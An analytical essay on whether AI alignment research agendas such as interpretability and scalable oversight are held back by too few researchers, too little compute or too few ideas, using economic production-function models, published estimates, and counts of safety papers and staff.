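# Measuring the returns to added researchers and compute in alignment research

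## The dispute over what limits an alignment research agenda

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, treats it as one part of safety research, separate from interpretability and from testing and evaluation. Most people in the field use "alignment" more broadly, to include interpretability. They tend to organize their work into research agendas, each with a shared goal and methods.

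An alignment research agenda is labour-limited if adding researchers would speed it up most. It is compute-limited if the greatest speedup would come from more computing power, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. It is idea-limited if progress depends on a new insight that adding researchers or compute would not reliably produce.

A lot of money depends on what limits alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites both and points out that chips running safety research serve no customers and train no stronger models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace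 the US frontier* (2026) proposes a legal minimum, for example 25% of a frontier company's compute. If the agendas that receive this compute are short of people or insight instead, much of it will add little progress. A foundation that pays salaries runs the opposite risk, because the researchers it funds may lack the compute they need.

### Interpretability and scalable oversight

Two agendas come up often in this argument. One is interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a language model's internal state as a long list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. It said the list is hard to read because each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

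Its answer was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, training minimises both the reconstruction error and a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Some latents match things a person can name, such as one Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.

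Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Chatbots learn partly from human ratings of their answers, but this training stops working when raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones. One family of techniques gives human evaluators help from AI. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says it is an open question how far such help can go. He finds it hard to imagine it enabling average online crowdworkers to judge new string theory research.

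Weak-to-strong supervision is a laboratory version of the same problem. Researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising more capable AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), score a method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score with the method − weak teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

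If the teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A method that brings the student to 70% closes half of it, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

### Too few people

Wen and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, make the bluntest case that a shortage of researchers limits alignment research. They say they have far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them. On their account, the shortage also holds back work that depends on new ideas, because researchers who spend time on well-specified problems have less time for the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgement.

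Wen and colleagues' remedy for the shortage of researchers is the automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments on its own. On weak-to-strong supervision, their agents beat methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. Once agents can do the research, more compute can relieve a shortage of researchers, so anyone who proposes to double an agenda's compute has to say whether the addition will run experiments or AARs. Wen and colleagues expect the shortage to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing the evaluations that agents optimize against.

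Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, make the same diagnosis for the narrower task of fixing failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception or sycophancy (a model agreeing with whatever its user believes). They write that the time goes into repeatedly proposing a method, running the experiment, and checking that the fix holds in new situations and has not damaged the model's general abilities. They distinguish this work from scalable oversight, which they class as hard to supervise, so their claim does not cover that agenda.

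Both papers give the shortage as their reason for building a system that supplies research labour, but neither measures it. Their authors do this work themselves, which makes them well placed to know about a shortage but hardly neutral.

Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment theorist, held a more qualified view. In an answer he called off the cuff, he guessed that in the long run alignment would resemble other research areas. A few people would contribute far more than the rest, but because contributions complement one another, many researchers in a large, healthy field could still have a big marginal impact. He thought it would be hard to expand quickly, since newcomers need mentorship and discussion that only existing researchers can provide. He also thought researchers had no good idea of what they should be trying to do, and no obvious test case, because the systems they worried about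 did not exist yet. For the short term, he put the bar for new researchers at roughly that for a tenure-track post at a top university.

On Christiano's view, doubling the staff could bring poor returns if it happened within a year and good returns if it took ten. The speed of the increase matters as much as its size, which is easy to forget when comparing agendas that grew at different rates.

### Too little compute

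The case for compute depends more on the agenda. The AI Futures Project claims only that some agendas need large amounts of compute, either beforehand to do the science or while a system is running, for instance to monitor it better.

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supplied the clearest example of compute as the limit. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of latents from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and judged them a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. The company wrote that finding the full set with the same technique would take vastly more compute than training the model had. Hiring more researchers would not reduce that requirement unless one of them invented a more efficient technique.

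It is less clear that anyone needs the full set of latents. Anthropic added that it still had to find the circuits that use them and show that the safety-relevant latents could make a model safer. More compute produces a larger dictionary, but whether that counts as progress in interpretability is part of the dispute.

### Too few ideas, and too little time to have them

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He sees each skilled newcomer with their own vision pushing in a new direction. For example, John Wentworth's arrival did not speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, and their programmes do not help each other either. Collaborators and support staff might make one such person twice as fast.

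His explanation is that the space of possible approaches is extremely broad, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and those intuitions lead in different directions. He also reports that he tried several ways of getting research leaders to pursue the same direction, and failed.

Strictly speaking, Soares thinks the scarce resource is serial time, meaning years of thought that have to follow one another. But he belongs with those who think ideas are the limit, because those years are needed for insight. In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could complete in parallel in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

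The work takes 25 years whether 184 or 364 people do it. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and some line of research would complete all 900 parallel person-years but bring AGI two years closer. That research would finish nine tenths of the work but leave only 24 years for pieces that need 25, so the work would not be finished before AGI arrived.

This argument follows entirely from the 25-year pieces, which Soares assumes. He supports them with historical examples, such as the conceptual rebuilding behind general relativity and modern algebraic geometry, and says his actual view is more complicated.

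In a more pessimistic sketch, each visionary would succeed after exactly 30 years, so extra visionaries would save no time. That result depends on the fixed date. Suppose instead that each of *n* independent programmes needs at least *s* years, and after that has a constant chance of success at any moment, with an average further wait of *m* years. The first success then comes after *s* + *m*/*n* years on average. If *s* is 0 and *m* is 30, ten programmes cut the expected wait from 30 years to 3, as perfect stacking would. If *s* is 25 and *m* is 5, they cut it from 30 years to 25.5.

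Researchers who never help each other can still shorten the search a great deal if the unavoidable minimum, *s*, is small. Soares grants that new people save some time in expectation, so the dispute is mainly about the size of *s*, which no one has measured.

Wentworth has a different reason for doubting that more researchers would help. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says most people in AI safety work on problems because they are easy, when they should work on the plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He calls this "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. If he is right, recruits will mostly work on easy problems too. But the essay largely assumes that the field has this problem, and Wentworth expects many readers to disagree.

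### What each diagnosis predicts

The diagnoses come apart when one input changes and the others stay put.

| If the agenda is... | Researchers double | Compute doubles | A new idea arrives, people and compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-limited | Large gain: people take up promising projects that were waiting | Small gain: few people have time to use the chips, unless the chips run AI researchers | Small gain at first: the idea joins the queue |
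| Compute-limited | Small gain: more people share the same chips | Large gain: bigger or more numerous experiments | Large gain only if the idea makes results cheaper in compute |
| Idea-limited | More papers, little more progress, and a somewhat better chance that someone finds the insight | Larger versions of experiments that were not settling the question | Large gain, after which people or compute may become the limit |

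A shortage of mentors, which Christiano points to, can also limit an agenda. Doubling the junior staff without adding mentors may fail even where there is plenty of work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that structural barriers, particularly a lack of institutional capacity, are holding up automated alignment research. A small gain from adding people therefore does not prove that an agenda needs ideas.

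The last column is hard to test because nobody can produce an insight on demand, but interpretability may have had one in 2026. The case for SAEs rested on the belief that individual neurons are too tangled to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers describe its computation as sparsely as SAEs do. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can study most networks directly, without first training a second model to untangle them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

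If this holds up, much of the compute needed in 2024 is no longer necessary, and an agenda that looked compute-limited was partly limited by the lack of an idea. It may not hold up everywhere. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Explanations in terms of neurons would then get longer as models grow, and the agenda would again need more people or compute.

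### Why the question belongs to one agenda at a time

Soares thinks only some alignment work is serial. His rule of thumb is that work close to observing how present systems behave is easy to divide among many people, while work that needs the right theoretical concepts is hard to divide. His clearest example of the first kind is many people studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools, which is close to what interpretability researchers hope to do. Someone could therefore agree with him about theoretical work and still want to hire interpretability researchers.

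Carlsmith makes a related distinction based on how people check the results. Some research has a clear metric to improve, some works like normal science, with experiments and testable predictions, and some is conceptual, where evaluators can do little except think about it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, likewise separates empirical from conceptual research, and he classes benchmark design as conceptual even though in practice the same people do both. A single agenda can therefore contain work with different limits, so asking what limits research is more meaningful for narrower units of work.

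A total for the whole field hides differences between agendas. Suppose that doubling the researchers lifts one agenda from 10 useful results a year to 18, and another from 10 to 11. The field's total rises 45%, from 20 to 29, but the first agenda gains 80% and the second only 10%. A funder who relied on the total would hire too few people for the first agenda and too many for the second.

Even when the question is narrowed, people can disagree about what counts as a useful result. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution. According to gustaf (2026), who published the transcript, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Two people who disagree that much about how hard the problem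 is could read the same ten papers and disagree about whether they are progress at all.

### Average and marginal returns

Suppose ten researchers in an agenda produce 20 useful results a year. Ten more join, compute stays the same, and the total rises to 24. The average return is now 24 ÷ 20, or 1.2 results per researcher. The marginal return, the extra results per added researcher, is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. Using the average to estimate the newcomers' contribution would overstate it threefold.

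An agenda's average output per researcher can also understate what new researchers would add. If the first ten spent their time building tools that the next ten could use immediately, the newcomers might produce more per person than the founders did. An agenda's past results show only the average, which by itself is weak evidence of how much the next hire would contribute.

All three diagnoses are claims about marginal returns, which economists often express as elasticities, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Each diagnosis is about which input has the larger return, so a labour-limited agenda may still gain something from more chips. Elasticities do not account for prices. Doubling a team of ten and doubling its computing cluster can cost very different amounts, so a funder with a fixed budget may do better to buy compute even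 where researchers are the scarcer input.

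## How returns to researchers and compute are defined and estimated

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A simple one for an alignment agenda is

progress = A × L^a × C^b

*L* is the number of researchers, *C* is the compute they use, and *A* is the stock of ideas they can draw on. Progress is what the agenda produces in a year. The exponents *a* and *b* are the elasticities for researchers and compute.

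Doubling *L* multiplies progress by 2^*a*, which is 1.23 if *a* is 0.3 and 1.74 if *a* is 0.8. The imaginary agenda that went from 20 results a year to 24 when its staff grew from ten to twenty has an *a* of about 0.26. By the same formula, the eleventh researcher added about 0.5 results a year and the twentieth about 0.3.

An agenda is labour-limited if *a* is well above *b*, and compute-limited if *b* is well above *a*. It is idea-limited if both are small, so that progress speeds up mainly when A rises.

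C includes the compute that runs experiments but not the compute that runs automated alignment researchers, which counts as labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI could speed up AI research, therefore uses three inputs: human researchers, the compute that runs AI researchers, and the compute that runs experiments.

The ideas term, A, is harder to estimate because nobody observes it. Analysts usually estimate the effect of the inputs they can measure and attribute the remainder to ideas. But that remainder also includes the effects of better software, good mentors and errors in the headcount, so a large remainder is weak evidence that a lack of ideas is limiting an agenda.

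### Why doubling the staff rarely doubles the output

Some early models of economic growth implied that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of productivity. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradict this prediction, and proposed a modified model. In a later version, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it as

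growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If two teams spend the year on the same experiment, the second adds little, and λ is below one. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Jones also allows λ to be one or more, which would suit an agenda where researchers help each other as much as Christiano hopes.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the one before, as one would expect if researchers solve the easy problems first.

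λ and β matter over different periods. Over a few months A hardly moves, so the effect of extra staff depends on λ, which plays the role of *a*. Over decades the extra staff also use up the easier problems. If effort grows at a steady rate, the stock of ideas ends up proportional to R^(λ/β), and economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. An agenda can gain a lot in the year after a hiring round and still have a low λ/β.

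*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. It compares research effort with productivity growth across industries, products and firms. Its most quoted case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew at about 35% a year throughout, so each researcher's contribution to that growth rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

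Jones calculates that if λ is one, β is about 0.2 for Moore's Law and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually leave the stock of ideas about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been with a β of 3, and 32 times as high with a β of 0.2. Since two cases from the same research programme differ this much, they give little reason to expect any particular figure for interpretability.

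An exponent below one can also come from researchers sharing a fixed amount of compute. If twenty people use a computing cluster that ten people used before, each gets half as much compute, so progress may not double even if nobody duplicates work and the problems get no harder. New recruits may also be less productive than existing researchers.

### When the return to people depends on compute

In the simple formula, doubling the staff has the same percentage effect whether a team has one chip or a million. That is hard to believe. Economists often use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function instead:

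effort = [(1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) + γ × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, so clever experimental design can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a team with plenty of one input is soon limited by a shortage of the other. If σ is exactly one, the formula reduces to L^a × C^b, with *a* and *b* adding up to one.

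Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. The table shows what happens when the number of researchers doubles from one unit to two.

| Compute available | Effort with 1 unit of researchers | Effort with 2 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 83% |

The same agenda and methods look compute-limited in the top row and labour-limited in the bottom row. A university group short of chips and a company team with plenty could both report their experience of interpretability accurately and still disagree about whether it needs more compute or more researchers.

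### Estimates from AI laboratories

There are no comparable estimates of σ for an alignment agenda. The nearest evidence concerns AI research in general and comes from people studying whether AI systems that do research would run short of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

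The method estimates how easily compute can replace researchers from how companies respond to changes in relative prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade studied. If a 10% fall in its relative price leads a company to use much more than 10% more compute per researcher, compute is evidently a good substitute for researchers. If the company hardly changes the mix, it probably needs the two in fixed proportions.

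Measuring compute in raw operations gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. But frontier models also grew enormously, and an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be too small to reveal much about a model from 2024. A second version therefore uses the number of experiments near the size of the current frontier model as the input, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

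The answers are opposite because compute can be counted in units, which got cheaper, or in frontier-sized experiments, whose cost rose faster than wages did.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and they had little data for either. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed from one press report about OpenAI in 2024 that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which alone would produce much of its very close fit.

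Whitfill and Wu's finding that researchers and compute are substitutes is less robust than they suggest. They describe all their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity of substitution (σ) from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below one means the two are complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

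*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model for the tasks that make up AI research, but leaves out experimental compute. Its author accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour, in which case limited compute would hold back progress.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a different quantity, the returns to research effort, by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs. They take algorithmic efficiency to be tripling each year, meaning that a given capability takes a third as much training compute to reach as it did a year earlier. They assume that research inputs also triple each year, which gives a return of about one.

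Other growth rates they list for algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The same division would give returns from about 0.4 to 2.1, although the rates cover different parts of the training process. The calculation also leaves out the growth of AI research labour, for which they lack spending data. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. Counting that labour would raise the growth of inputs and lower the estimated return.

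They also describe how to estimate elasticities from a company's budget. Suppose a company spends a third of its research money on people and the rest on compute. If people accounted for more than a third of the combined elasticity, the company could get more done by moving a dollar from compute to people. A company that minimises its costs would already have done so, so one can infer the elasticities from its spending shares. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing frontier models.

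The shares of spending on researchers and compute show only what the company believes about its returns. The method is even weaker for alignment, because an alignment team inside a company often receives an allocation of chips instead of buying them, and an academic group may have a compute grant that it cannot spend on salaries. Neither budget shows how the team would have chosen to divide its spending between researchers and compute.

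### Where current returns stand

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, objects that people who use CES models this way make a hidden assumption about the starting point. In the table above, a team with one unit of each input could not exceed an effort of 2, however many researchers it hired. The version he criticised limited AI companies to roughly four times their current speed.

He imagines a company with today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Bob could do the same calculation and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make his company only four times faster. Real companies already work far more than four times faster than Bob would, so his conclusion is absurd. The calculation works only if neither input is badly short at the start, and the curve does not show whether this condition holds.

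Greenblatt also argues from history that compute and labour are not strong complements. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the labour devoted to frontier research by three or four. If the two were strong complements, one should have become a hard limit by now, but companies still want more of both.

Tom Davidson defended giving researchers and compute equal weight in his model. He inferred that both have high marginal returns because AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and their researchers keep asking for compute. He found the historical argument against this simple model fairly compelling, but thought it was weaker if the second input is frontier-sized experiments, since the number a company can run has not grown by anything close to eight orders of magnitude.

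I think Greenblatt's point matters even more for alignment, where salaries and chip purchases say less about returns.

To apply a CES model to interpretability, a funder would first have to find out how short of people and compute the field is now. Most of the dispute is about this question.

### Why past data rarely reveal the exponents

Fitting the formula to an agenda's yearly headcount, compute and results may not determine *a* and *b*, because very different exponents can fit the same data. Economists call this an identification problem.

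An agenda might have 10, 20, 40 and 80 researchers in four successive years, use 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute, and produce 5, 10, 20 and 40 results. Each year, researchers double, compute quadruples and results double. If the stock of ideas is constant, any pair with *a* + 2*b* = 1 fits perfectly. If the stock of ideas also grows, many more pairs fit.

| *a* | *b* | Yearly growth in A | Fit to the four years | Effect of doubling researchers only | Effect of doubling compute only |
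|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | None | Exact | × 1.74 | × 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | None | Exact | × 1.15 | × 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 41% | Exact | × 1.07 | × 1.15 |

The rows describe a labour-limited, a compute-limited and an idea-limited agenda, which cannot be distinguished using the historical data. Another ten years of the same growth would not change this, but a year in which only one input, researchers or compute, rose sharply would help.

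In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting Jones's equation, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined the US productivity data used by Bloom and colleagues and found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research effort. A correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size for separating λ from β by 1 − ρ², which is about 0.05 here, so about 67 years of these data are only as informative as about three years of uncorrelated data.

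The best fit put λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio λ/β was estimated more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only assuming λ is above zero. The data could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that, but the belief that researchers matter has to rest on something other than this data.

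Erdil and colleagues got better estimates from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computation it needed to play at a given level, and its research input by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. This input rose and fell instead of growing in step with the output. With 255 data points, they estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and their ratio at 0.83, all with fairly small errors. Cunningham and colleagues' shortcut, which divides the growth rate of output by that of input, would have put the ratio at 2.4, nearly three times as high.

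Most alignment agendas have only a few years of history, too few for such methods. Erdil and colleagues suggest a Bayesian approach for such cases, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist. Using a single growth figure for software that solves linear programming problems, they got a ratio of about 1.1, with a 90% range of 0.25 to 3.1. This range is far narrower than the one they started with, but it still includes both steeply diminishing and strongly increasing returns. The result also depends on whether they chose the right equation, which cannot be tested with one data point.

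The choice of model affects the estimates even where data are plentiful. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of the exponent on research effort, which range from 0.10 to 0.85. Estimates from Porter and Stern's study of rich countries alone range from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the specification.

### Delays, reverse causation and units

Delays between research and its results also make returns harder to estimate. Suppose results take two years to appear and the staff doubles every year. This year's results then come from a staff a quarter the size of today's, so results per current researcher understate productivity by a factor of four. While the staff grows at a steady rate, nobody can detect the delay from the totals, because the staff of two years ago is always the same fraction of today's. After a sudden expansion, the delay becomes visible because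 the new researchers seem to achieve nothing for a year or two.

Results can also affect headcount. Suppose an insight doubles an agenda's results, and the excitement draws in twice as many researchers over the following year. Anyone who compares headcount with results will credit the recruits with progress that came from the insight. The bias can go the other way if funders send people to problems where progress has stalled. Erdil and colleagues warn that such bias could overturn even their Stockfish result.

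The standard remedy is an instrument, something that changes the number of researchers and affects progress only through that change. One study of Stockfish looked for an instrument and did not find one. Economists have had more success in other settings, using grants and migration as instruments.

Estimates of research productivity also depend on how output is measured, and more than one measure can be valid. Moore's Law is a good example, because everyone agrees on how to count transistors. Bloom and colleagues measure output as percentage growth, and on that measure research productivity fell 18-fold. But transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, which multiplied them by roughly 700,000, so productivity measured in transistors added per researcher rose enormously.

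Alignment has the same problem, and its researchers also don't agree on what to count. If a new method raises the performance gap recovered from 0.90 to 0.95, the score rises by about 6%, but the remaining gap halves. Fitting the formula to the score will therefore give smaller exponents than fitting it to the remaining gap, even when the data come from the same experiments.

It is also hard to decide which inputs to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out whose research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Interpretability has a similar problem because its researchers rely on open models and software that other people built. An analyst who leaves those people out will attribute their work to A.

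Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment to avoid much of this problem. An AI company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, so that the two inputs don't rise and fall together and promising projects don't attract more of both. They concede that this would be expensive. Using AI agents as the extra labour would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be beliefs rather than measured outcomes, and would depend on what each manager counts as progress.

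## What publication and headcount figures show

Without an experiment, the easiest evidence to collect is the field's public papers, staff pages and grants. All three have grown quickly since 2022. Papers have grown so much faster than staff that simply comparing the two gives an implausibly high return to hiring, and most of the reasons for the gap have little to do with what an extra researcher adds.

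### Papers at three conferences

A public tracker of AI safety research, released in 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers to sort them into four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

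| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the largest subfield, and 164 are on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight averages about 20 papers a year, so one productive group could noticeably change the subfield's growth rate.

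The tracker comes with a warning that much safety work appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. AI control, which tries to stop untrusted models from doing harm, has nine papers in eight years, so conference papers alone would suggest that almost nobody works on it.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field built from 323 dated events, includes keyword searches of arXiv preprints. Its search for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and related terms found 34 papers in 2020, 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. (The 2025 figure matches the tracker's eight-year total by coincidence.) An earlier version also searched for the word "interpretability" alone, which brought in many general machine learning papers, and dropping it cut the count severalfold. The growth trend is therefore more reliable than the number of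 papers in any year.

### Why another count found 1,282 papers in 2025

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. To test this, Silva counted safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The count rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, far above the tracker's 744, but the share of accepted papers reached 6.4%, close to the tracker's 6.1%.

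Most of the difference comes from the choice of conferences. Silva adds AAAI, a general AI conference, as well as three conferences on language technology and three on ethics. This brings the 2025 total to 20,160 papers, 65% more than the tracker covers. Applying the tracker's share of safety papers to that total would give about 1,225.

The definitions also differ. Silva's safety class covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note, reducing 3,172 candidates to 2,182. The tracker scores how central safety is, but does not apply an equivalent filter to its total.

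The close match between the two shares adds only limited confidence in them, because the methods are so alike. Both teams used DeepSeek models, gave them only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into four classes with nearly the same names. Silva also compared labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who use a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and explanation. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27% met Silva's definition. Silva classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

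The definition also affects which agenda seems to have led the field. The tracker's makers report that adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's count, interpretability and closely related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. The two differ probably because Silva treats the robustness of narrow image models as reliability research.

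Interpretability's share of papers had fallen from 56% to 32.5% by 2025, but its output rose about 22-fold, from 19 of 34 papers to about 417 of 1,282.

### Counting the people

The best-known headcount, Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time researchers as one. His 2025 update raised the estimate to about 600, with another 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

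To get these numbers, he listed organisations and estimated the safety staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He calls the final figures intuitive guesses. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations, and an exponential curve fitted to it grows by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years.

Ten of the organisations are labelled as interpretability groups, with 122 people in total. Anthropic has 40, the start-up Goodfire 29, the research lab Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12, and the other six have eight or fewer each. Six of the ten opened in 2024. The labels are rough, because all of Anthropic's 40 count as interpretability staff even though the company also works on other agendas. Scalable oversight has no label of its own and falls under miscellaneous research, so the list has no staff figure for it.

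Commenters disputed McAleese's count. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it covered only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He said it left out many academics who do similar work without the label, as well as several Chinese institutes that do use it. He also said his own centre had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed.

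The figures for AI companies look low. McAleese gives a total of 90 technical safety staff for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She meant that this was alarmingly few, but a large airliner carries several hundred people.

An undercount matters for estimating returns only if the share of people missed changes over time. If McAleese missed half the field in both 2022 and 2025, his finding that staff doubled still holds. But in the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he guessed that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations he could list, which would mean he missed a larger share in 2025.

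*Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's separate count of safety articles, gives some idea of how much research McAleese's list leaves out. The three biggest producers of these articles are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Tsinghua University is fifth. McAleese's list includes 30 people at Google DeepMind and 20 at a Stanford centre, but has no entry for Carnegie Mellon or Tsinghua.

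McAleese's figures understate how fast the field grew because they overstate its size in the early years. For simplicity, he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. His curve shows about 50 people in the field in 2015, while a reader who was around then remembered 30 at most.

### An elasticity of four

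Putting the two series together gives an estimate of *a*, the elasticity for researchers in the formula progress = A × L^a × C^b. Between 2022 and 2025 the tracker's safety papers rose from 48 to 744, or 15.5-fold, while McAleese's technical staff doubled. If papers stand for progress and nothing else changed, then

2^a = 15.5, so *a* = log 15.5 ÷ log 2 ≈ 3.95

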